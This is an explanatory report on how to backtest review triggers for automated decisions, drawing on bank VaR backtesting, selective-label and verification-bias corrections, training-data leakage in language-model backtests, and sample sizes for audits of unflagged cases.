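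The bound depends on the confidence level, as any zero-failure bound does. For the safest grade, it is 0.07% at 50% confidence and 0.46% at 99%. Defaults also tend to cluster in recessions, so Pluto and Tasche gave a version for correlated defaults, with higher bounds.

### When some misses cost far more than others

So far every exceedance has counted the same, whether the bank lost slightly more than its forecast or ten times as much. The 1996 framework says that the second is a greater concern, but the zones ignore the difference. Expected shortfall takes it into account. It is the average of the VaR over all levels from *p* upwards:

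$$\text{ES}_p = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \text{VaR}_u \, du$$

For losses with a continuous distribution, expected shortfall is the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the VaR. Two banks can both have a 99% VaR of $10 million while one has an expected shortfall of $11 million and the other $100 million.

The same thing can happen with review triggers. Suppose the hypothetical organisation's 200 critical cases would cause harm of very different sizes if nobody caught them:

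| Harm per case | Cases | Total harm | Missed by trigger A | Missed by trigger B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 180 | $1.8 million | 10 | 8 |
| $200,000 | 18 | $3.6 million | 0 | 1 |
| $10 million | 2 | $20 million | 0 | 1 |
| All | 200 | $25.4 million | 10 | 10 |

Both triggers have a miss rate of 5%, but trigger A's misses cost $100,000 and trigger B's cost $10.28 million. The misses account for 0.4% of the total harm under A and 40% under B.

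It is tempting to conclude that the organisation should simply report the harm-weighted rate. But that rate depends almost entirely on two cases. A trigger that misses half of all $10 million cases would still catch both of them a quarter of the time, and would then look excellent. If misses are independent and equally likely for all cases, a standard formula gives the number of equally weighted cases that would measure the rate just as precisely. With harms $w_i$ it is

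$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

which here is about 3.2. Two hundred critical cases are a decent sample for estimating how often the trigger misses, but for estimating how much harm it misses they are worth about three.

Lopez tried an early form of severity weighting on bank models. Each exceedance scored one point plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeded the forecast. In the simulations, the model that gave more weight to recent days scored worse than the true model 75% of the time, compared with 52% when the score only counted exceedances. But the score never identified a model whose loss forecasts were too high, because such a model has fewer and smaller exceedances. A trigger that sends every case to review would likewise have a perfect severity score, so an organisation also has to look at the share of cases it sends to review.

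### Counting at several levels

Regulators now use expected shortfall to set capital, but the Basel zones still count VaR exceedances. One difficulty is that no scoring rule for expected shortfall alone always favours the forecaster with the right figure. In *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016) point out that ranking two forecasters differs from checking one forecaster against actual losses, and they offer a simple way to do that check.

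Their test counts losses beyond several VaR levels, such as the four evenly spaced levels 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. An accurate model should have an average of 6.25 losses beyond the first level in 250 days, spread evenly over the four bands that the levels mark off. Too many losses in the top band suggest that the model underestimates extreme losses, even if the total count is normal.

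The study applied its tests to a bank that assumes normally distributed losses when the true distribution has a heavier tail. In one case, the true expected shortfall was 24% higher than the bank's figure, but the true 97.5% VaR was slightly lower, so counting exceedances at that level would make the bank look too cautious. Tests that used at least four levels detected such errors much better than a count at one level.

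In the mildest case, where the true expected shortfall was 17% above the bank's figure, Kratz and colleagues' most powerful test still needed four years of data (1,000 trading days) with at least 16 levels, or eight years (2,000 days) with at least four levels, to achieve more than 70% power.

### Betting against the forecast

A newer approach, e-backtesting, uses the size of each exceedance directly and lets the bank check the result every day. Wang, Wang and Ziegel introduced it. Oestmann and Dickhaus extend it in *On E-Backtesting* (2026) and work out how much data it needs.

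The approach relies on e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One can think of it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, nobody can expect to profit from the bet, so a large payout is evidence that it is false. For a day's loss *x*, a VaR forecast *z* and an expected shortfall forecast *r*, the e-value is

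$$e = \frac{\max(x-z,\,0)}{(1-p)(r-z)}$$

The payout is zero on every day without an exceedance. At the 99% level, an exceedance of exactly the average size the model predicts pays 100, and one that goes twice as far beyond the VaR pays 200. If the forecasts are right, exceedances occur on 1% of days and pay 100 on average, so the average payout across all days is 1.

Someone who starts with one dollar and bets a fraction λ of their money each day has

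$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1-\lambda+\lambda e_{t+1})$$

This running total is an e-process, which means that its average stays at or below 1 whenever one decides to stop, if the forecasts are right. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches a high value:

$$P\left(\sup_t M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

A bank can therefore check the total every day and reject the model as soon as the total reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting an accurate model. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly and stops when the result suits them.

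Suppose the bettor stakes 1% a day. A day without an exceedance multiplies the total by 0.99. An exceedance of the predicted size multiplies it by 1.99, and one that goes twice as far beyond the VaR multiplies it by 2.99. After a year with five exceedances of the predicted size, one dollar becomes $2.66. If all five go twice as far beyond the VaR, it becomes about $20.40, just enough to reject the model. Both years fall in the same Basel zone because each has five exceedances.

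The bettor must choose each day's stake before seeing the outcome. A poor choice lowers the test's power but doesn't raise the probability of a false alarm above the limit. The best choice depends on how the model's errors are spread over time. In a simulation where the model underestimated risk only in certain periods, the test detected the problem within 1,000 days 36% of the time when stakes were based on all past data, and 65% of the time when they were based on the last 50 days.

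Those figures use a rejection threshold of 3.5, because the guaranteed threshold of 20 is very strict in practice. In simulations with accurate forecasts and 1,000 days, the total reached 20 less than 0.2% of the time and 3.5 about 3% to 4% of the time. Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend the lower threshold for a test at roughly the 5% level, though Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee that level at 3.5.

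### How many exceedances the bets need

Oestmann and Dickhaus calculated sample sizes for a bank that gets the VaR right but underestimates how far losses exceed it. The table shows the sample sizes that give an 80% chance of detecting, at the 3.5 threshold, that the bank's figure for the average excess is half the true one. It covers the most favourable case, in which all exceedances have the same size.

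| VaR level | Observations needed | Years of trading | Average number of exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 216 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 99% | 1,137 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 12,139 | 49 | 12 |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, hardly changes. The test needs about a dozen exceedances at any level, so the bank has to wait longer when they are rarer. The same was true of critical cases and ordinary records.

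The test needs more observations when the sizes of the losses vary. At the 99% level, the requirement rises from 1,137 observations to 3,670 (about 37 exceedances) if losses follow a normal distribution, and to 4,406 if the distribution has heavier tails.

Most of the simulations stopped at 6,000 observations, or about 24 years of banking days, which contain an average of six exceedances at the 99.9% level. In one heavy-tailed case, the bank's figure for the average excess was a tenth of the true value. Detecting this error with 70% power still took 5,487 observations at the weakest threshold (2.2) and more than 6,000 at 3.5.

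Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that, however many observations a backtest uses, there is a loss distribution whose true expected shortfall is far above the forecast, and the test will probably miss it. Their proof uses a loss so rare that it probably won't occur during the test, and so large that it dominates the average. For example, a disaster with a daily chance of 1 in 100,000 has a 94% chance of not occurring in 6,000 days, and the record would then look the same whether the disaster would cost a million dollars or a billion.

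An organisation can protect itself against this by limiting the harm that one automated decision can do. If the software cannot release a transfer above $50,000 without a person's approval, the organisation only needs to check that this limit works. It doesn't need data to show that the software never releases a $10 million transfer without approval.

### From trading days to individual decisions

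The same arithmetic applies to a review trigger. Suppose the organisation tolerates a miss rate of 5% and knows what happened to 50 past critical cases. It expects 2.5 misses, as a bank expects 2.5 exceedances. Under the Basel rule for setting the zones, the green zone again extends to four, and a trigger with a 10% miss rate stays in it 43% of the time, about as often as a bank model with double the intended rate. With all 200 of a year's critical cases, the green zone would extend to 14 misses and the 10% trigger would stay in it only about 9% of the time.

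Labels are easier for a bank to get than for the organisation. A bank learns its profit or loss every evening without paying anyone to find out, so it gets 250 labels a year whether or not anything went wrong. The organisation would have to examine about 25,000 randomly chosen decisions to find 50 critical cases. Most of its decisions never get a label, and a critical case that the trigger missed looks like any other unflagged case until someone complains or checks.

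Severity is also harder to measure. A trading loss is already an amount of money, but when a reviewer stops a bad decision, the harm never happens, and someone has to estimate how large it would have been.

Even for banks, whether a day counts as an exceedance depends on how the loss is measured. Fee income can hide a trading loss, and trades made during the day can cause one that the model was not designed to predict. The Basel Committee therefore has banks count exceedances twice, once using actual results and once using the results they would have had with the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher of the two counts determines the bank's zone.

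## Can past outcomes be trusted as labels?

The sample sizes so far assume that someone knows which past cases were critical. Most organisations have to work this out from old records kept for other purposes. These records may lack the outcome or contain one that the review itself changed. Adding more records with the same faults makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

### Refused loans never default

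A lender backtesting a new model knows whether the applicants it approved repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. People's earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes, so the labelled cases aren't a random sample of all cases.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. If the new system rejected a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment data showed who was right. If the system approved an applicant whom the officer had refused, there was no repayment data. D'Amour calls such applicants the ambiguous set. Suppose a system would approve 6,000 applicants, and officers approved 5,000 of them, of whom 200 defaulted. The officers refused the other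 1,000, so nobody knows how many of those would have defaulted. The default rate under the new system could be anything from 3.3% (200 of 6,000) to 20% (1,200 of 6,000), and ten times as much data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records. This assumption can be wrong, because a loan officer may have refused someone over something noticed at the interview that never went into the file. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data give a single answer only if the missing labels are missing at random among cases with the same recorded details. Otherwise, they give a range.

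*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City to test whether an algorithm could predict better than judges who would fail to appear in court. Outcomes existed only for defendants whom judges had released, because a defendant in jail cannot fail to appear. The researchers could partly work around this because which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges had similar mixes of cases.

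The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the researchers knew which of those failed to appear in court. They had the algorithm "jail" the riskiest of these released defendants until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. The second most lenient fifth of judges had a jailing rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth, and 9.9% fewer failures to appear. With the same increase in jailing, the algorithm would have cut failures to appear by 20.1%.

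This comparison needs no guesses about missing outcomes, because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released, but it assumes that lenient judges were no better than strict ones at using information outside the record. It also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in those outcomes from similar defendants to get their best-known estimate, 24.7% fewer failures at the judges' own release rate. They report qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges saw that was not in the data.

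An organisation could use the same idea if one office reviewed 20% of its cases and another 5%, for reasons unrelated to the cases. The first office's labels would show some of what the second office's trigger misses, but nothing about the 80% that neither office reviewed.

Where no such accident exists, the organisation can state how much it assumes the hidden cases might differ from the observed ones. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assumes that the odds of a bad outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between hidden cases and observed cases with the same recorded details. If 4% of observed cases go wrong and Γ is 2, the rate in similar hidden cases lies between 2.0% and 7.7%. The organisation can't estimate Γ from the data, so it has to justify its choice from knowledge of the business.

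Mansouri applies this to the average loss in the worst cases, which banks call expected shortfall, and shows that two models with identical records can have very different true tail losses. Recovering some of the hidden labels narrows the range of possible losses. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when the method picked the most informative cases, compared with 16% when cases were picked at random.

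### Unchecked cases look harmless

Most of the missing labels for a review trigger are in the cases it did not flag. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Doctors usually send patients for a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only after an abnormal screening result, so they rarely discover the cancers that screening missed.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

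| Screening result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among biopsied patients, screening caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal results had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal results. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same screening result:

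$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_+ r_+}{n_+ r_+ + n_- r_-}$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal results, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the cancer rates among those biopsied. That gives 100 × 50/75 = 66.7 cancers among patients with abnormal results and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal results. The corrected recall is 66.7/116.7, or 57%. Corrections in real studies can be smaller. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, the correction lowered recall from 97% to 86%.

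The key assumption is that, among patients with the same screening result, the choice of whom to biopsy was unrelated to who had cancer. Organisations often violate this assumption. Suppose an organisation investigates 50 unflagged cases because customers complained, and finds that five were critical. Applying that 10% rate to all 95,000 unflagged cases in the running example would give 9,500 missed critical cases, when the true number is ten. Auditing a random sample of the unflagged cases satisfies the assumption by design.

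Even then, the correction is unstable when the audit finds few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal results had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical screening test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%. By contrast, a heart-scan study with 32 known misses had a stable recall of 65%, which would have changed by only about three points with 25 or 40 misses.

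In the running example, an audit of 1,000 random unflagged cases cannot produce the true recall of 95%. The audit has a 90% chance of finding none of the ten misses, which would give a corrected recall of 100%. If it finds one, the organisation projects 95 misses across the pool, and the corrected recall drops to 67% (190 of 285). The organisation should therefore report an upper bound on the number of misses instead of a corrected estimate.

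### When review prevents the harm

A reviewer stops a transfer to a fraudster, and the customer loses nothing. If the organisation labels cases by whether a loss occurred, it will record this one as a false alarm.

Suppose the software would have decided all 200 critical cases wrongly. The trigger sends 190 to reviewers, who stop 171 and let 19 through. Those 19 and the 10 unflagged cases are recorded as losses, so the trigger appears to have missed 10 of 29 critical cases, or 34%, when it actually missed 10 of 200, or 5%. If the reviewers had stopped all 190, the only recorded losses would be the 10 misses, and the apparent miss rate would be 100%. A team that used these labels to build a new trigger would train it not to flag the cases that reviewers handle best.

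Bail records have a similar problem. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains that jailed defendants appear in court because they are detained, so their appearance reveals little about whether they would have come voluntarily. The study tested five ways of filling in these labels and notes that all such methods rest on assumptions nobody can verify.

In intensive care, acting on a prediction can make it come true. Doctors who expect a comatose patient not to recover may withdraw life support, and the death then seems to confirm their view. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, more than half, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had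 limited it or another fatal complication had intervened. A model trained with all these patients labelled as unable to recover largely learns to predict when doctors limit treatment.

For each of these patients, Shen and colleagues therefore asked three to five specialists to independently read a summary and estimate the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. They treat these estimates as informed opinion and score them separately from known outcomes. A test on known outcomes alone would have hidden two findings. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the others, and bringing the team's own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on known outcomes.

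An organisation can do the same with the cases its reviewers stopped, asking experts what would have happened if the software's decision had gone through. This is often easier than in intensive care, since an investigator may be able to confirm that a recipient was a fraudster. It takes experts' time, though, and they should not know what the original reviewer decided.

Luck can also make the outcome a poor guide to the quality of the decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions by language models, stresses that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. If the software pays a fraudster and the receiving bank happens to freeze the account, the customer gets the money back, but a trigger that let the payment through still failed.

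### Labels that people assigned

Many records contain only an employee's decision, with no outcome. A backtest against such labels measures agreement with the employee. In the New York data, judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear. If the judges' decisions were the labels, nearly half of this group would count as safe, and an algorithm that copied the judges would get a perfect score.

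Proxies for the true label cause similar problems. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. An organisation that measures harm by refunds would likewise miss harm to customers who never complained. More data of the same kind won't expose the problem. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that biased labels and real differences between groups can look identical in the records, so telling them apart usually takes experts or a dedicated study.

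Labelling errors weaken a clean result in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose labellers check *n* random unflagged cases and find nothing critical. If they recognise only a fraction *s* of the critical cases they look at, the clean sample limits the rate of *recognised* critical cases. To bound the true elusion rate *e*, one divides by *s*:

$$e \le \frac{1-\alpha^{1/n}}{s}$$

With 3,000 clean cases and perfect labellers, the 95% bound is 0.1%, or about 95 missed critical cases in a pool of 95,000. If labellers recognise only 80% of critical cases, the bound rises to 0.125%, or about 119 cases. The organisation can bring it back to 0.1% by labelling 3,750 cases instead of 3,000.

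But this correction requires *s*, the share of critical cases that labellers recognise, which also has to be estimated from a small sample. If labellers recognise 40 out of 50 known critical cases, the 95% lower bound on *s* is about 68%, and dividing the limit by 0.68 raises it by nearly half. The original limit and the bound on *s* can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined result has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%.

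The 50 test cases should also resemble the ones the trigger misses, because a fraud that looks ordinary may get past both the trigger and the labeller. If labellers overlook everything the trigger overlooks, *s* is zero for the cases that matter, and every sample will look clean.

Labellers can also mark harmless cases as critical, which does even more damage when critical cases are rare. Suppose they recognise all 200 critical cases among 100,000 but wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as critical. That adds 998 false critical cases. If these errors are unrelated to the trigger, about 950 of them are in the unflagged pool. Together with the 10 real misses, they make the trigger seem to miss 960 of 1,198 critical cases, or 80%. A second labeller who checks every apparent critical case, flagged or not, would remove most of these errors but would not find the critical cases that the first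 labeller overlooked.

### Outcomes in a model's training data

A backtest of a language model's decisions can also mislead because the model's training text may describe how the old cases turned out. The model can then score well by recalling the outcomes instead of judging the cases.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested for such memory by giving the model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price rose that day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model put a probability of 99.99% on "up". It was very unlikely to give any answer for dates after its training data ended. They then had the model predict share returns from news headlines. Its predictions were more strongly related to actual returns where recall was high, and a one-standard-deviation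 increase in recall strengthened the link by about 32%. In data from after the training period, recall made no significant difference.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured the effect by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but including the outcomes in only one copy's documents. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One document per question improved the score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

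A partial memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score considerably. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give a 30% chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the error falls by three quarters, to about 0.12.

The effect was also largest on the questions where a forecast made without knowing the outcome would have been furthest off. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest. This is a problem for tests on critical cases, because many are critical due to outcomes that would have surprised a reasonable person. A model may detect a famous fraud in a backtest because it remembers the case, but still miss the next fraud.

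How much of this applies here depends on the cases. A general-purpose model's training data probably doesn't include a company's internal payment records, but it may well cover large bankruptcies or court rulings. The risk is greater if the company has trained the model further on its own case files, or if the backtest files include notes added after the outcome.

Leakage can also come from what the system looks up. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for 393 old forecasting questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One page that Google returned was a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. On 93 questions, a model's Brier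 score was 0.24 with pages without leaks, about as good as always answering 50%, and 0.11 with pages that contained strong leaks.

Exposure to later data doesn't always improve forecasts, however. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of financial forecasting models whose training data ended in different years. In the main US comparison, versions trained on data from after the forecast date were less accurate in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast period. These models learn from series of numbers, and patterns from later years may not have fit earlier markets. A text model, by contrast, can read a plain statement of what happened. So a tester who finds that the training period overlaps with the backtest has found a broken rule, but still has to measure whether the score is too high.

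Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after the end of its training data, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five did significantly better on the older questions, which the check would wrongly flag as leakage. A model legitimately knows more about the months just after its training ended than about later ones. Distinguishing this from memorisation requires an outside reference, such as a second model that has a similar pattern of knowledge but cannot have seen the outcomes. Using such references, they found one clear sign of leakage, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose score changed abruptly at the end of the training period. They found no clear sign in five other models that the simple check would have flagged,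 though their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned after the decision date doesn't solve the problem because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge the date of their own knowledge. Frozen copies of the files and web pages from the decision date prevent leaks through search, but not through the model's memory. The safest approach is to test only on cases whose outcomes came after the training data ended. For the example organisation, a model whose training data ended six months ago leaves about 100 critical cases. If there are no misses among them, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3%, compared with 1.5% for a full year of cases.

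Hindsight can also enter through the choice of cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Newspapers then write less about it, so a test built from later news will contain few questions about its future, although forecasters could reasonably have asked many before it shut down. An organisation that draws its backtest from accounts that are still open makes the same mistake, because it leaves out customers whose accounts it closed after a fraud.

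### Outcomes that come in clusters

Even with correct labels, critical cases that share a cause, such as one fraud ring, give less information than the same number of independent ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In this formula, *m* is the number of cases per cluster, not the miss rate. The correlation ρ is 0 if cases in a cluster are unrelated and 1 if the trigger always catches all of them or misses all of them. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect.

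A zero-failure test with 59 critical cases normally certifies a miss rate below 5%. If the cases come in clusters of five with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 59 cases provide about as much information as 27 independent cases.

| Cases per cluster | ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 59 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 42 | 6.9% |
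| 5 | 0.3 | 27 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 16 | 17% |

To certify 5% with clusters of five and ρ = 0.3, the organisation would need about 130 critical cases. Adding cases from the same few fraud rings would not be enough, because larger clusters raise the design effect.

The design effect describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a sample with no misses. It tends to understate the number of independent cases that such a sample is equivalent to. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of clustered misses, the same 59 cases are equivalent to about 36 independent ones when the true miss rate is 5%.

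Estimating ρ is harder. A sample without misses contains no information about whether misses tend to occur in the same cluster, and resampling its clusters only produces more samples without misses. The organisation can estimate ρ from the misses of an earlier trigger, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count each cluster as a single case.

### What a usable label record contains

The health-data recommendations ask for documentation of who chose the labels, how they generated them, and which labels depended on individual discretion. For backtesting a review trigger, the record of each case should include:

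- a frozen copy of the information available at the time of the decision, with later notes kept separately;
- the software's proposed decision and the trigger's result, with the version of each and, for a language model, the date its training data ended;
- the reason someone labelled the case (random draw, trigger, complaint or later loss) and, for a random draw, the probability of selection;
- what the reviewer did and what happened afterwards, as two separate entries;
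- who labelled the case, under which definition of "critical", and whether they knew if the trigger had flagged it;
- each labeller's answer before any discussion, with "unknown" as a permitted answer;
- whether the label is an observed outcome or a judgement about what would have happened without review;
- the customer, document template or incident that links the case to others.

Most old records will lack some of this information. A missing template number is a minor problem if someone can reconstruct it from the file. A missing reason for selection is more serious, because nobody can then tell which cases the sample represents. A team can still use cases without a recorded reason to design a trigger, but not to certify it.

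## How can one show that few critical cases escaped review?

An organisation knows most about the cases its trigger flagged, because people have reviewed them. It can use the labels from those reviews to count the critical cases the trigger caught and the false alarms it raised. It cannot work out how many critical cases the trigger missed, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no amount of data from flagged cases would change this.

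### Why labels from reviewed cases are not enough

Suppose reviewers in the running example have correctly labelled all 5,000 flagged cases and found 190 critical ones. Someone proposes a method for computing an upper bound on the missed mass from these labels, and claims that the bound will be right at least 95% of the time, no matter which unflagged cases are critical.

If every unflagged case were relabeled as critical and the flagged cases stayed the same, the reviewers would see the same data, so the method would produce the same bounds. But the missed mass would be 95% of all cases. For its guarantee to hold here, the method must return a bound of 95% or more at least 95% of the time, so it must also do so in the real situation. The unflagged pool is 95% of all cases, so the missed mass was known to be at most 95% before the review, and the 5,000 labels add nothing to that.

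The argument works just as well without the relabelled world's 95,000 disasters a year, which an organisation would notice. If 190 unflagged cases were critical instead of ten, the trigger's recall would be 50%, and the reviewers would still see the same 5,000 cases. An organisation could easily overlook 180 more bad decisions among 95,000, especially if the victims don't complain.

Outside records, such as complaints and recorded losses, may still rule out very large numbers of missed cases, although these records have gaps of their own. An analyst could also fit a curve to the share of critical cases at each risk score and extend it below the trigger's threshold. The conclusion then depends on the curve's shape below the threshold, where no cases were reviewed, and the flagged cases can't confirm that shape.

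### Sampling the unflagged pool

The remedy is for people to label a random sample of the unflagged cases. If they find *k* critical cases among *n*, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound *U* on the elusion rate, and

$$\text{missed mass} \le p_0 \times U$$

where $p_0$ is the unflagged share of all cases. The organisation knows $p_0$ without any labels, because it can simply count how many cases the trigger flagged.

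This binomial bound treats the cases as independent draws from a continuing process. If the organisation only wants to know how many critical cases escaped in one particular pool, such as last year's, it can use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a fixed collection. Suppose a pool of $N_0$ cases contains *M* missed critical ones. The probability that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

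$$\frac{\binom{N_0-M}{n}}{\binom{N_0}{n}} \le \left(1-\frac{n}{N_0}\right)^M$$

The right-hand side is easy to understand. Each missed case has a chance of $n/N_0$ of being in the sample, and all *M* of them have to stay out of it. With *k* critical cases in the sample, the upper bound is the largest *M* for which a count of *k* or fewer still has a probability of at least δ. To rule out *m* or more missed cases with a clean sample, it is enough to label

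$$n \ge N_0\left(1-\delta^{1/m}\right)$$

The hypergeometric and binomial bounds are nearly equal for small samples but differ for large ones. If people labelled all 95,000 unflagged cases, they would know that exactly ten were critical, and the hypergeometric bound would be ten. But the miss rate of the process that will produce next year's cases would still be uncertain. An organisation therefore needs the hypergeometric bound to decide whether to reopen last year's decisions, and the binomial bound to decide whether to keep the trigger.

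Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example in which a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and people label 300 of the remaining 70,000. The aim is to show that the filter missed fewer than 1,000 relevant sentences. The bounds below have 97.5% confidence.

| Relevant sentences found among 300 | Upper bound on missed sentences | Share of all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 0.85% |
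| 1 | 1,287 | 1.29% |
| 2 | 1,668 | 1.67% |

A clean sample meets the target, but a single relevant sentence is enough to miss it.

The organisation could instead sample from all its cases, flagged and unflagged. In this example that would take 431 labels instead of 300 for the same bound, because 30% of the labels would go to flagged cases, where there can't be any misses. Sampling only unflagged cases saves less when they make up a larger share of the total. In the running example, where they are 95% of all cases, it saves about 5% of the labels.

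These bounds hold only if the organisation fixed the trigger before anyone saw the audit labels, which is harder to do when choosing among several thresholds. The bounds also depend on labellers recognising every critical case they look at.

### Why no cleverer audit needs far fewer labels

A simple random sample may seem wasteful. An auditor could choose each case in light of what the earlier ones showed, follow up suspicious patterns and stop when satisfied. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this freedom can't help much. They consider any audit with two properties:

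- if *m* or more critical cases were missed, it wrongly certifies "fewer than *m*" with a probability of at most δ;
- if none were missed, it certifies "fewer than *m*" with a probability of at least 1 − β.

When nothing was missed, the average number of unflagged cases *T* that such an audit labels must satisfy

$$E[T] \ge (1-\beta-\delta)\,\frac{N_0}{m}$$

The proof plants critical cases where the auditor will probably not look. Run the audit on a pool with no critical cases, and note which *T* cases it labels. Then pick *m* cases from the pool at random, make them critical, and run the audit again with the same random choices. The chance that at least one planted case is among the *T* labelled ones is at most $mT/N_0$. If none is, the auditor sees the same harmless labels in the same order, takes the same decisions at every step and passes the pool, this time wrongly. So the audit wrongly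 passes the planted pool with a probability of at least

$$(1-\beta) - \frac{m\,E[T]}{N_0}$$

and this must not exceed δ. Rearranging gives the lower bound.

Choosing cases adaptively doesn't help, because an auditor who has seen only harmless cases has nothing to adapt to. Labelling the whole flagged pool doesn't help either, because the planted cases aren't in it.

To rule out 22 missed cases in a pool of 95,000, with β and δ both at 5%, any valid audit must label at least 3,900 unflagged cases on average. The simple random sample needs about 12,100, so a better design might save up to two thirds of the labels. Ruling out half as many missed cases takes about twice as many labels. The theorem covers audits that must be valid wherever the misses are, so targeted sampling can go below this minimum only by assuming something about where they are likely to be.

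### From missed cases to a miss rate

Since missed mass is prevalence times miss rate, an audit that limits the missed mass to *u* can limit the miss rate only with the help of a lower bound *a* on the prevalence:

$$\text{miss rate} \le \frac{u}{a}$$

Suppose the organisation labels 3,000 unflagged cases and finds none critical. At 95% confidence, up to 93 critical cases may still have escaped review. With 190 caught, the lower bound on recall is therefore only 67% (190 of 283).

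This calculation is possible because people reviewed every flagged case and recorded which were critical. Where they haven't, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use a two-pool design, with one random sample from the unflagged pool and another from the flagged pool. The first gives an upper bound on the number missed, and the second a lower bound on the number caught:

$$\text{recall} \ge \frac{\text{lower bound on caught}}{\text{lower bound on caught} + \text{upper bound on missed}}$$

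In their example, people also label 500 of the 30,000 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant. The filter therefore caught an estimated 6,000 relevant sentences, with a lower bound of 4,983. With at most 853 missed, recall is at least 85.3%. Each of the two bounds can be wrong 2.5% of the time, so this minimum recall has 95% confidence. If the unflagged sample had contained one relevant sentence, this minimum would have been about 79%, and with two, about 75%.

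The filter example is easy because it has about 6,000 relevant sentences. In the running example, 300 clean labels from the unflagged pool would still allow up to 942 missed cases. Even if all 190 caught cases were known, the guaranteed recall would be only 17%.

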